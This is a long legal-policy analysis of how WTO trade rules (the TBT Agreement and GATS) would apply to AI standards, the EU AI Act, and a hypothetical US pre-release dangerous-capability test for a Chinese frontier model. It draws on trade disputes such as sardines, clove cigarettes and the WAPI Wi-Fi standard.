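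The EU would start by denying that Article 2.4 applies, because Article 17 deals with how a company is organised, not with a product. The complainant could reasonably reply that Article 17 covers the design, testing and monitoring of specific AI systems. But the complainant would also need ISO/IEC 42001 to be about products, because it may not be a "standard" in the treaty's sense if rules about a company's organisation are outside the treaty.

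A complaining state would have less trouble showing that the standard is relevant. In the sardines case, a standard was relevant if it related to the subject of the regulation, even if it covered more products than the regulation did. ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 of the EU AI Act overlap widely, for example on risk assessment and testing, and ISO published the standard several months before the EU adopted the Act.

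Whether the EU used the standard as a basis is more debatable. The complainant would say that two texts with different ideas of risk and different objectives cannot have the close relationship that the Appellate Body requires, and could quote the Commission's own assessment. The EU would answer that the texts differ but do not contradict each other. The sardines regulation banned something that the standard allowed, whereas a company can follow both ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17. But avoiding contradiction is only the minimum requirement, and the EU would struggle to show that ISO/IEC 42001 was the main source for a law it had proposed in 2021.

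The case would probably depend on whether ISO/IEC 42001 can achieve the EU's objectives. The complainant has a better argument than the Commission's summary suggests. The standard's risk assessment also covers harm to individuals and societies, and a company selling in Europe could treat the AI Act as one of the requirements it must commit to meeting. The complainant could also argue that Article 2.4 covers "relevant parts" of a standard, so the EU should at least have accepted clauses such as those on internal audits and staff competence, where the definition of risk makes little difference.

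The EU would reply that ISO/IEC 42001 cannot guarantee the EU's chosen level of protection, because it lets each company decide how much risk to accept. The treaty lets the EU choose its own objectives, and the tuna panel judged whether a standard would be effective at the level of protection the United States had chosen.

I expect the EU would win on this last point, because the complainant has the burden of proof and the text of ISO/IEC 42001 supports the EU's description of it. The "relevant parts" argument is harder to answer. JTC 21's draft of EN 18286 includes a clause-by-clause comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, which helps the EU show that it did not ignore the international standard but also helps the complainant show that many of that standard's clauses were suitable.

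### Countries absent from the committee

If SC 42 writes a standard on testing frontier models, WTO members with no seat on the committee will have the same duty to use it as the countries whose experts drafted it.

Suppose the standard includes a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The test is available in English and Chinese, and passing in either language is enough. A government with no seat on the committee wants developers to test in its national languages too, because models often behave less safely in languages with little training data. Its regulation would contradict the standard. If its experts had been on the committee, they could have asked for a sentence allowing national authorities to add languages. Now the government must either accept a test that is a poor measure of how safe the chatbot is for its own users or be ready to defend departing from the standard.

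The usual reply is that the exception for inappropriate standards protects such a country. The country chooses its own objectives, and an exporter's government would struggle to prove that an English test is effective and appropriate for people who speak another language. Article 12.4 also protects the country by recognising that developing countries should not have to use standards unsuited to their development, financial and trade needs. This reply is legally strong, and the government in this example would probably win.

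But the exception helps most in litigation, and few governments want to litigate. Before any dispute, a government that departs from the standard must notify other members if its rule could significantly affect trade, answer their questions, and have evidence that the standard is inadequate. The EU had a large legal service and still lost the sardines case on the evidence. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists may find it safer to copy the standard, which also brings the presumption in Article 2.5. Countries that helped write the standard rarely face this choice because they could fit the text to their own needs, so the burden of using the exception falls mainly on countries that did not take part.

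An absent country could also challenge the standard's status by arguing that SC 42 is not open in practice, because the cost of taking part excludes developing countries in the way the sixth principle warns against. The tuna ruling gives this argument some support, since it covers disadvantages in practice as well as in law. However, the Appellate Body was discussing rules of entry, and SC 42's rules do not keep these countries out. A panel would probably hesitate to deny an ISO standard international status because some national bodies cannot afford to take part.

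Article 12.5 of the treaty requires members to take "such reasonable measures as may be available to them" to make sure that international standards bodies allow active and representative participation, taking into account the special problems of developing countries. That wording is too loose to oblige any particular government to pay for a delegate's time.

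## A mandatory safety test before release, examined under WTO rules

There is no international standard yet for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so a country that wants to make such a test compulsory has to write its own. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals on frontier models, none of which is law. Two of them would require a check on a model before its release.

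### What the American bills require

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would mandate safety frameworks and incident reports, penalise violations, and let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone inside or outside the company uses them.

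The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Its first version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and its lead Democratic sponsor has since revised it.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Yes | Models must meet government safety standards | No |
| Who checks | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators | Independent verifiers |
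| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether to release a model, but they must publish a report on its capabilities and risks no later than its release. The largest developers must also hire a licensed verifier to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and can renew the 90-day order only on new findings.

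The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would probably cover a foreign laboratory whose model Americans can download. Under the bill, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others in interstate or foreign commerce, and the definition of a developer is not limited to American companies.

### One law and one exporter

Suppose Congress goes further than any of these bills and requires every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act) to pass a dangerous-capability evaluation run by a federal laboratory before anyone may release it in the United States. To pass, the model must not give substantially more help with a biological, chemical or cyber weapon than a person could get from public sources.

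A Chinese developer has finished a model above the threshold. The company wants to publish the weights for free, sell access to a copy on its servers in China, and supply another copy to a factory that builds it into robots for American warehouses. The model fails the federal laboratory's test. Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so China would have to bring one on the developer's behalf.

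### Is the model a good or a service?

The TBT Agreement covers goods. Services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which asks different questions of the same law.

| Form of the model | Agreement that probably applies |
|---|---|
| Copy inside a robot | TBT Agreement |
| Weights to download | Unsettled |
| Paid access over the internet | GATS |

The robot is an easy case. It crosses the border as a physical good, and what its software can do is one of its characteristics, just as a phone's radio frequencies are. Paid access is also fairly easy, because the customer sends questions and gets answers but never receives the model.

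Downloadable weights are hard to classify as a good or a service. A person who downloads them gets a lasting copy to run, alter and pass on, much like a buyer of software on a disc, which customs officers treat as a good. It would be odd to classify the same file differently because it was downloaded. But countries' tariff schedules list physical objects, and WTO members have argued since 1998 about how to classify downloads. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the Appellate Body held that China's promise to open its market for distributing sound recordings also covered distribution over the internet. The United States won that case and could now cite it to argue that distributing weights is a service.

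China would have good reason to challenge the test under the TBT Agreement, where it could argue that the test is unnecessary without pointing to a specific US commitment. Most of the useful GATS obligations apply only in sectors that a country has listed in its schedule of commitments. The United States has listed most computer services, with few limits, so China might have a GATS claim, but it would first have to show that access to an AI model is one of the listed services.

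The GATS also has a gap for open weights. Many Americans would use the Chinese model through an American cloud company that had downloaded it. The GATS protects foreign suppliers, but the supplier of this service is the American cloud company, so the Chinese developer's protection would depend largely on whether its weights are goods.

#### If the GATS applies

Article XVI of the GATS bars certain limits on market access in listed sectors, mostly numerical ones such as quotas on suppliers or transactions. In *US – Gambling* (2005), Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting. The Appellate Body held that a complete ban on remote supply in a sector the United States had opened amounted to a quota of zero. By this reasoning, a law that admitted any model that passed a safety test would probably survive Article XVI, because it would set no quota, while a law that barred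 all models hosted abroad would not.

Ordinary licensing rules come under Article VI instead. A government must decide applications within a reasonable time. It also may not undermine its commitments with technical standards that are vague or more burdensome than necessary and that nobody could reasonably have expected when it made those commitments. Nobody in 1994 expected capability tests for chatbots, so the outcome would depend on whether the test was clear and no more burdensome than necessary.

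If China proved a breach, the United States could turn to Article XIV, which permits measures necessary to protect public order or human life. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body agreed that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, but the defence failed because a separate statute appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A release test that exempted American cloud companies would risk the same result.

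The burden of proof also differs. Under Article XIV, the United States would have to show that its test was necessary, whereas under the TBT Agreement, China would have to show that it wasn't. Governments can't always choose one treaty, because WTO rulings since the 1990s have allowed a single measure to fall under both. A law that covers robots, downloads and paid access should be drafted to satisfy both treaties.

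#### Duties before release

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests AI models, set limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues say the Act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits like these may fall outside the TBT Agreement, which covers product characteristics and the production methods related to them.

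*EC – Seal Products* (2014) is the closest ruling. The EU had banned seal products but made exceptions, including one for hunts by Inuit communities. The Appellate Body held that rules about who hunted the seal, and why, did not lay down product characteristics. It said a production method must have a "sufficient nexus" to a product's characteristics, but did not decide whether the EU's rules met that test.

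A duty to remove virology papers from the training data would probably meet it, because removing them changes the information the finished model contains. A duty to guard the data centre would not, because a model is the same whether or not it has been stolen. If a company uses a model only for its own research, there may be no traded product at all. The United States would also struggle to enforce such duties in a foreign laboratory, except by refusing to let the finished model into its market.

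### Equal treatment under Article 2.1

We assume for the rest of the analysis that downloadable weights are goods. Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement requires the United States to treat the Chinese model no less favourably than "like" American products or "like" products from other countries.

*US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012) is the leading case. In 2009 Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove and fruit to keep young people from starting to smoke, but it exempted menthol. American companies made nearly all the menthol cigarettes, while most of the clove ones came from Indonesia, which challenged the ban at the WTO and won.

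The Appellate Body began with likeness, which depends on how closely products compete. It looked at their physical properties, uses, tariff classification and appeal to consumers, and treated health risks as relevant only if they affected competition. Under this approach, two open-weight models that write code about equally well would count as like products even if one is better at designing toxins, because few customers choose a model for its knowledge of toxins.

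The next question is whether the law has a detrimental impact, meaning that it worsens the competitive position of the imported group. If most open-weight models above the threshold are Chinese, a test that many of them fail would have this effect even though the law never mentions China. The law would still not be in breach if the harm to imports comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction that the government applies even-handedly.

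The exemption for menthol failed this last test. The United States argued that banning menthol would leave millions of addicted smokers in withdrawal and feed a black market. The Appellate Body was not convinced, because the addictive ingredient is nicotine, which smokers could still get from ordinary cigarettes. Menthol also masked the harshness of tobacco, which was the reason for banning the other flavours.

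The AI equivalent of the menthol exemption could be an exemption for models already on the market. Companies and hospitals have built services on these models, so lawmakers would be tempted to exempt them. If most of the exempt models were American and some were as capable as the new Chinese model, China could argue that Congress had again exempted a domestic product that posed the same risk as the imported one. A deadline for testing older models too would make this argument much weaker.

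A stricter test for open weights is easier to defend. The laboratory might test a closed model with its safeguards in place but remove an open model's refusals before testing it, because users can do the same with a little extra training. More Chinese models might then fail, but the distinction is based on risk, since a developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The July FRONTIER Act makes a similar distinction, listing the release of weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment. To be even-handed, the laboratory would have to remove the refusals from American open models as well.

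Thresholds based on company size carry less legal risk than one might expect. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years need a verifier. This requirement would cover the largest American companies and exempt many foreign ones, but WTO law does not stop a country from burdening its own companies more than their foreign competitors.

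### Is the test necessary?

Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not meeting it. The treaty lists human safety and national security as legitimate objectives, so China would gain little by challenging the test's aim. The dispute would be about how much the test achieves, how much trade it prevents, how bad the harm would be if the aim were not met, and whether a less restrictive measure would work as well.

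In the dispute that Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia brought over Australia's plain packaging law, the panel addressed these questions by looking at experiments on how people react to plain packs, and at smoking and sales figures from after the law took effect. The figures were hard to interpret because Australia had enlarged its health warnings at the same time and was raising tobacco taxes. The panel still found that plain packs, together with the other measures, helped to reduce smoking.

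The panel then rejected all the complainants' alternatives, including higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco. Part of its reasoning was that plain packs restricted trade by making people smoke less, so another policy that cut smoking just as much would also cut imports just as much. The Appellate Body upheld the outcome in 2020.

The American release test would restrict trade differently, by keeping the failed model off the market completely and delaying safe models while they wait for a result. An alternative that stopped the same dangerous models would not help our Chinese developer, but it could still be less restrictive overall if it let safe models through sooner.

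#### Weak evidence

It is unclear how well today's evaluations predict real harm. A model may answer virology questions correctly without enabling a novice to grow a virus, or may answer them incorrectly but do better with the right software. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods "that do not yet exist".

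China could argue that the test achieves less than the United States says if it passes dangerous models, and restricts trade needlessly if it fails harmless ones. The compute threshold raises a further doubt. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and avoid the test. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

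The weak evidence also hurts China's case, perhaps more, because China has the burden of proof. It would have to use the same immature science to show that some alternative protects Americans equally well. The TBT Agreement also doesn't require the full scientific risk assessment that WTO rules on food safety demand. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), a case about used tyres and mosquito-borne disease, the Appellate Body accepted that a government can show that a measure contributes to its goal by reasoning about future effects, as long as it tests its assumptions and supports them with evidence. The possible harm is also grave, since the July FRONTIER Act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

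Deference has limits, however. The EU lost the sardines case because it could not back up a claim about what shoppers believed. A laboratory that had never checked whether its test distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones would be in a similar position. It could strengthen its case by testing older models whose record is already known, publishing how often repeated runs give different results, and measuring whether people with access to a model do better at a task than people without it.

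#### Alternatives China could propose

One is a voluntary review, in which the federal laboratory tests only the models that developers submit. Its weakness is that a developer who expects to fail can decline to take part.

Another alternative is the approach of the July FRONTIER Act, which relies on published reports before release and emergency orders afterwards. This is a serious option for paid access, because the developer can switch off the model or add a filter within hours. A later order would then prevent most of the harm while restricting trade much less than a mandatory test. The approach hardly works for open weights, because an order cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded, so the case for testing before release is strongest for these models.

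China might also argue that the two governments should have negotiated a shared test first. Antigua made much the same argument in the gambling case, and the Appellate Body rejected it because the outcome of talks was uncertain.

The test would probably survive Article 2.2 for open weights if the laboratory had reasonable evidence that the test works. It would be more vulnerable to challenge for models that stay on their developers' servers, because a milder remedy exists for them.

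### Running the test fairly

A valid rule can still break WTO law if officials administer it badly. Articles 5 and 6 of the TBT Agreement, which cover conformity assessment, apply to the evaluation itself. Hiring private verifiers, as MONITOR and FRONTIER would, does not avoid these duties, because under Article 8.2 a government may rely on private bodies only if they comply with most of the same rules.

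#### Strictness and queues

Under Article 5.1.2, a procedure must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence, considering the risks of getting it wrong. Thorough testing is easy to defend because a mistake about a pathogen could kill many people, but repeating the full set of tests after a small update to the model is harder to defend. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that first sold access to a model and later released its weights could need a second risk assessment. That assessment should concentrate on what releasing the weights changes, such as how easily users can remove the model's refusals.

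The laboratory must also work as fast as it can and process foreign applications in an order no less favourable than that for domestic ones. It must publish its normal processing time or tell applicants how long they can expect to wait.

The SAFE AI Act is awkward here because it could delay Chinese models more than American ones. With government evaluators working inside American companies, a domestic model could be nearly through its tests on the day training ends. A Chinese model would start its tests later, because the United States cannot put officials inside a company in Hangzhou without China's agreement. In *Russia – Railway Equipment* (2018), a panel accepted that Russia could treat Ukrainian suppliers differently while its inspectors could not travel to Ukraine safely, because the suppliers were not in a comparable situation. The United States could argue the same if China refused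 to admit evaluators, but its case would be stronger if it had offered a reasonable substitute, such as early testing on a secure server in a third country.

#### Fees and secrets

Fees for foreign models must be equitable compared with fees for similar domestic ones, allowing for extra costs such as travel. Charging by the amount of work involved is better than charging everyone the same fee, which a giant company could easily pay but a university group might be unable to afford.

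The laboratory may ask only for the information it needs, and must protect the Chinese developer's trade secrets as well as it protects those of American companies. The developer will publish its weights, so early access to them is less sensitive than it would be for a closed model, but a leak before the launch could give a competitor months of the developer's work. A demand for the source code or the training data would be much harder to justify, and some trade agreements have separate rules on source code.

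The government also has reason to keep its questions about weapons secret, because publishing them would teach people who might misuse the information and let developers train on the test. But Article 5.2.2 entitles the applicant to precise and complete results so that it can correct the fault. Article 10.8.3 partly resolves this conflict by letting a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The laboratory could tell the developer which category its model failed and by how much, without revealing the questions. Article 5.2.8 also requires a way for the developer to complain, preferably to an official with clearance to read the full results.

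#### Results from foreign laboratories

Suppose a Chinese government laboratory has tested the model and passed it. Article 6.1 requires members to accept foreign results "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ, as long as they are satisfied that the results give equivalent assurance. The United States could first ask for talks about the laboratory's competence. If the Chinese test did not cover cyber weapons, or the laboratory refused to show its methods, the United States could reject the result.

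Accepting results from Britain while refusing even to consider China's would be riskier, because WTO members may not discriminate between foreign countries in comparable situations. It would be better to publish the criteria a laboratory has to meet and apply them to all laboratories. But a government will share its most sensitive tests only with allies, so laboratories in other countries cannot show that their own tests are equivalent. The United States could reasonably recognise foreign results for less sensitive risks and run the classified tests itself.

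The July FRONTIER Act leaves some room for foreign verifiers, since it defines a verifier as a licensed body operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". To get a licence, a body must be independent of the AI industry and have an adequate plan for assessing models. The licensing conditions do not include American ownership.

The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. A model might therefore have to pass separate federal, California and New York tests. The federal government would be responsible for all three at the WTO, so it would have good reason to persuade the states to accept one set of results.

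### Eight months for a three-month test

Because no international standard exists and trade could suffer, the United States would have to notify other members of its draft and give them a reasonable time to comment. The TBT Committee recommends at least 60 days. Article 2.12 also requires a "reasonable interval" between a regulation's publication and the date it takes effect, so that foreign producers can adapt. WTO ministers agreed in 2001 that this normally means at least six months, unless that delay would defeat the regulation's purpose. The clove cigarette ban took effect about three months after it became law, and the Appellate Body found that interval too short.

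The two periods add up to about eight months, even if officials need no time to read the comments. Now suppose the laboratory revises its test every quarter:

| Revision | Draft notified | Comments close | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January | 2 March | 2 September |
| 2 | 1 April | 31 May | 30 November |
| 3 | 1 July | 30 August | End of February |
| 4 | 1 October | 30 November | End of May |

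A new version still arrives each quarter, but each is eight months old when it takes effect. When revision 1 becomes mandatory for developers on 2 September, revisions 2 and 3 have been through consultation and are waiting to take effect, so the laboratory would have to pass or fail models using a test that its own staff had already replaced twice.

Much of this delay is avoidable, because the duty to notify applies only to changes that may significantly affect trade. If the rule specifies the dangerous capabilities to be tested, the pass mark and the method for choosing questions, the laboratory can probably replace old questions with new ones of similar difficulty without notifying anyone. A stricter pass mark or a new category of danger would still need the full procedure.

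In a real emergency, Article 2.10 lets a government regulate first and notify afterwards, as long as it explains the urgency and takes later comments into account. Article 2.12 also waives the waiting period in such cases, and Articles 5.7 and 5.9 make the same exceptions for test procedures.

If researchers discovered that a common training method gave models a dangerous new skill, the government could introduce a test for it immediately. But it could not plausibly declare an emergency every quarter on the grounds that technology is moving fast. Other WTO members would object that a predictable problem is not urgent. Temporary orders against particular models, like those in the July FRONTIER Act, are a more natural way to handle a sudden danger while a permanent rule goes through consultation.

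WTO procedure would not be the main cause of delay in the current American proposals. Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures, apart from emergency powers that would start almost immediately, would take 18 months to start. Eighteen months is more than twice the usual minimum under the TBT Agreement. The July FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the main rules after public consultation, and foreign governments could comment during the same period.

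### Buying only tested models

A government that does not want to defend a general ban could start with its own purchases, which the TBT Agreement does not cover. China has not joined the Agreement on Government Procurement, so Chinese suppliers have almost no right under WTO rules to access US federal contracts. The United States could require every model used by a federal agency to pass the laboratory's test, and revise the test as often as it liked.

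A testing requirement in government procurement would not cover models released as free downloads, so a person who wanted help with a weapon could download an untested one. Procurement could still affect the wider market if developers had every model tested to keep the government as a customer, but a company that makes its money elsewhere could ignore the requirement.

### How far do the security exceptions reach?

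A government that relies on national security under Article 2.2 must still restrict trade no more than necessary, but the security exceptions could remove that limit. Article XXI of the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, permits any action a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances, including dealings in arms or nuclear materials, and war or another "emergency in international relations". Article XIV *bis* of the GATS has similar wording for services.

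The United States has long maintained that each country decides for itself when the security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, though it left Russia considerable freedom to choose its response. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no sufficiently serious emergency in international relations. The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body no longer has any members to hear an appeal.

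A permanent release test would be hard to fit into Article XXI of the GATT as panels have read it. Rivalry over AI has not stopped the United States and China from trading with each other, and the risk of a terrorist using a chatbot is not obviously an emergency between states. A rule on AI help with nuclear weapons might fit the article's wording on nuclear materials better. It is also unclear whether a member can use Article XXI to excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement. The article refers to "this Agreement", the TBT Agreement has no general equivalent, and no panel has decided the question.

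Relying on the exception could also undermine the rest of the defence. The American case under Articles 2.1 and 2.2 is that the test treats dangerous models alike, whoever makes them. Claiming that relations with China are an emergency would suggest that the test was aimed at China rather than at dangerous capabilities.

### Safer and riskier designs

These choices would do most to decide whether a compulsory release test survives a challenge:

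| Choice | Safer | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | All above a technical threshold, with officials able to lower it | Extra tests for models from named countries |
| Existing models | A deadline for testing them too | A permanent exemption |
| Models on the developer's servers | Lighter checks, backed by emergency orders | The same ban that applies to open weights |
| Open weights | The same stripped-down test for every developer | A ban on publishing weights, whatever the test shows |
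| Pass mark | A stated amount of help with a stated harm | An "acceptable" risk, left to one official |
| After a failure | Reasons, a chance to fix the model and a quick retest | A bare refusal |
| Waiting time | A published deadline for all applicants | Priority for companies that host evaluators |
| Foreign laboratories | Open criteria for competence | A list of friendly countries |
| Updates | New questions under a fixed, notified method | An unannounced change to the pass mark |
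| Evidence | Published checks on whether the test predicts harm | Secrecy about the method as well as the questions |

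## China's WAPI rule and today's AI measures before the WTO

In 2003 China and the United States had a real dispute similar to the one over the hypothetical American release test, but with the roles reversed. China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to meet a Chinese security standard, and American officials objected on trade grounds. No WTO panel heard the case, which ended in a bilateral deal and then a vote at ISO.

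### A standard held by competitors

Wi-Fi devices encrypt what they send so that people nearby can't read it. By 2003, researchers had already published ways to break WEP, the encryption method then in common use. That November, China's Ministry of Information Industries declared WEP inadequate and said wireless products for the Chinese market would have to use a national standard, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). WAPI took effect on 1 December 2003, with a compliance deadline of 1 June 2004 (Consortium Standards Bulletin, May 2004). The Register (2004) attributed the six-month grace period to intense lobbying.

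China kept the encryption algorithm secret, so foreign manufacturers could not build compliant products from the standard alone. CIO reported that they had to license the technology through Chinese vendors or stay out of the market. Ellinger (2006), in slides for a Stanford course, counted 11 such vendors. Some also competed with the firms that needed the licence.

China defended the rule on security grounds. The American side had several answers:

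- China could deal with WEP's weakness without a separate national standard. IEEE, which wrote the Wi-Fi standard, was within months of finishing a stronger method, 802.11i.
- The rule favoured Chinese firms, since only they held the technology.
- China had apparently not notified the WTO. Critics wanted at least 60 days to comment, and said that manufacturers realistically needed six to 12 months to change their hardware and software.
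- ISO and IEC had already adopted IEEE's Wi-Fi standard as an international one, so the TBT Agreement required China to start from it.

China's security argument was stronger than its critics acknowledged. WEP was broken, so China could have argued to a WTO panel that the international standard was ineffective. But that flaw doesn't explain why only a few Chinese companies could hold the replacement.

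RCR Wireless News' *Intel, Bush administration get tougher on China* reports that Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, told senators the United States would have to use its WTO rights unless there was more progress on such matters. The threat was credible because the United States had filed its first WTO complaint against China in March 2004, over a tax on computer chips. Intel had also said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China rather than adopt WAPI.

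On 21 April 2004, after a day of talks in Washington, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely and to revise WAPI based on comments from Chinese and foreign firms, according to the office of US Trade Representative Robert Zoellick. *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline* reported that, as part of the same package, China also promised to enforce intellectual property law more strictly, while the chip tax stayed unresolved.

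Timing probably explains why the United States settled. A WTO complaint starts with up to 60 days of consultations, and a panel then needs most of a year at best, so a ruling would have come long after the June deadline. The talks gave exporters what they wanted within weeks. China avoided a ruling that other countries could have cited against its next national standard. As a result, no panel has ruled on whether a real security flaw justifies a national standard that foreign firms can get only from their rivals.

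### The vote at ISO

If ISO approved WAPI as an international standard, China could also cite the TBT Agreement to defend a revived mandate. In October 2005 China submitted a revised version for a fast-track ballot, alongside IEEE's 802.11i. InformationWeek reported in March 2006, from leaked documents, that 22% of the voting members supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i.

Fierce Network gave three reasons: most members trusted IEEE, China had developed WAPI in a closed process, and WAPI did not work with 802.11i. The closed process helped Chinese companies at home but gave foreign experts little chance to check the encryption.

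WAPI's promoters accused their rivals of "dirty tricks", as the Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reported. According to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*, a Chinese industry group said it had 49 pieces of evidence that IEEE had misled the national bodies, and blamed Intel's dominance of wireless standards. Intel had a large commercial interest in the result, but a margin of this size is hard to attribute to one company, and ISO confirmed the result that June.

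China continued to promote WAPI after American pressure stopped the general mandate. In a later position paper, the China National Body said that it would not adopt 802.11i as a national standard because of "security loopholes and structural weaknesses", and that the use of WAPI was growing fast. Chinese regulators later approved Wi-Fi phones only if they also supported WAPI, which favoured the standard less visibly than a general mandate.

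A country that lost a similar vote on an AI test could also keep favouring its own test. China would probably do better in an ISO ballot now because it has a larger role there.

### How a government objects today

The United States took its complaint to China directly. The usual way to object now is through the TBT Committee:

1. The regulating government notifies its draft to the WTO. Companies and officials can sign up with ePing, a public database, for email alerts on the products and markets they choose.
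2. Other governments send written comments, often after hearing from their exporters.
3. If the answers don't satisfy a government, it raises a specific trade concern at one of the committee's three regular meetings a year. Other members may support it.
4. The regulating government replies, and the concern can come back at every meeting until somebody gives way or loses interest.

A government can also raise a concern about a measure that nobody has notified. A government that wants a ruling has to start a separate dispute.

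WTO members submitted 5,206 TBT notifications in 2025, 56% more than in 2019, and raised 40 new concerns. Even if every new concern had been about a measure notified that year, more than 99% of the notifications would have drawn no concern. Old concerns take up much of the TBT committee's time. It discussed 79 at its hundredth meeting in November 2026, according to the WTO. A WTO monitoring report from late 2025 counted 201 concerns discussed over the period it covered. Of these, 11 were "persistent", meaning they had been discussed at least 16 times, which takes at least five years at three meetings a year.

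Some objections do lead to changes. At the November meeting, Britain, Australia and Canada reported progress in their concerns about an Indonesian law on halal products, and Mexico reported progress with South Africa. But the committee's agenda says little about how often this happens. The nearest figures come from the Council for Trade in Goods, a more senior body that hears concerns about all kinds of goods measures. According to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026), members had raised 241 concerns there between 1995 and May 2026:

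| Status | Concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 46 | 19% |
| Partly resolved | 39 | 16% |
| Unresolved, or no report | 156 | 65% |

The count relies on reports from the complaining governments, so some of the 156 may have ended without being reported. The TBT Committee may resolve a larger share, because technical complaints are often easier to settle than the political ones that reach the Council. On the other hand, a complaint counts as resolved if the complainant is satisfied, even if the regulating government changed its measure for unrelated reasons.

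### Which AI measures have come up

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO in 2021. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023), a presentation by a lawyer on the WTO's staff, quotes the draft's statement that it was limited to "the minimum necessary requirements" for protecting safety and fundamental rights. This wording is an advance defence against the objection that a measure restricts trade more than necessary.

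The draft covered AI systems "embedded or not into physical products", yet the EU notified it under an agreement that applies only to goods. Notifying the draft does not commit the EU to treating software as a good, and a cautious government may notify a measure as a precaution. But the notification gave other members a chance to discuss AI that runs only on a server. In June 2023 the committee held a session on AI under the heading of intangible digital products, so members were at least willing to discuss such systems.

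Early notification can leave foreign governments without a chance to comment on later changes to a law. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, so the comment period on the draft did not cover the duties that now matter most to frontier developers. The WTO committee asks members to notify again if they substantially rewrite a measure before adopting it, but EU lawmakers tend to settle such changes in the last weeks of a negotiation, when they are least willing to reopen the text.

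Other countries' AI laws raise the question of what a government has to notify. Since September 2025 China has required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to the user and some hidden in the file. A mandatory national standard sets out the technical details. Under the treaty, that standard is a technical regulation, as WAPI would have been, if what it regulates counts as a product. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also requires labels, adds safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing, and makes large foreign providers appoint a representative in Korea. The labeling rule is fairly clearly a product requirement, but having to appoint a representative is a condition for doing business, so a foreign government would do better to challenge it under the services rules.

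Cybersecurity is a better guide to the likely objections to AI rules, because governments have argued about it for longer. By June 2023 WTO members had notified about 80 cybersecurity measures, 65% of them since 2020. National security was the most common aim. According to Locks, the usual complaints were that the measures were unclear, too broad or discriminatory, that they departed from international standards, or that they restricted trade more than necessary. In a preliminary WTO study, the average concern about cybersecurity covered $159 billion of imports.

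### China against the EU's Cybersecurity Act

In 2026 it was China that complained about a foreign security rule, the new Cybersecurity Act that the European Commission had proposed on 20 January. Under the proposal, the Commission could designate a foreign country as "posing cybersecurity concerns". Suppliers based in or controlled from that country would then count as high-risk, and the Commission could ban their components from important systems in 18 sectors, including energy, transport and health. The proposal named no country, but most people assumed it was about China.

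The proposal relies on "non-technical risks", so a Chinese router could pass every security test and still be banned because Chinese law might require its maker to report flaws to the authorities first. High-risk suppliers would also lose their European security certificates and their place on the committees that write European cybersecurity standards.

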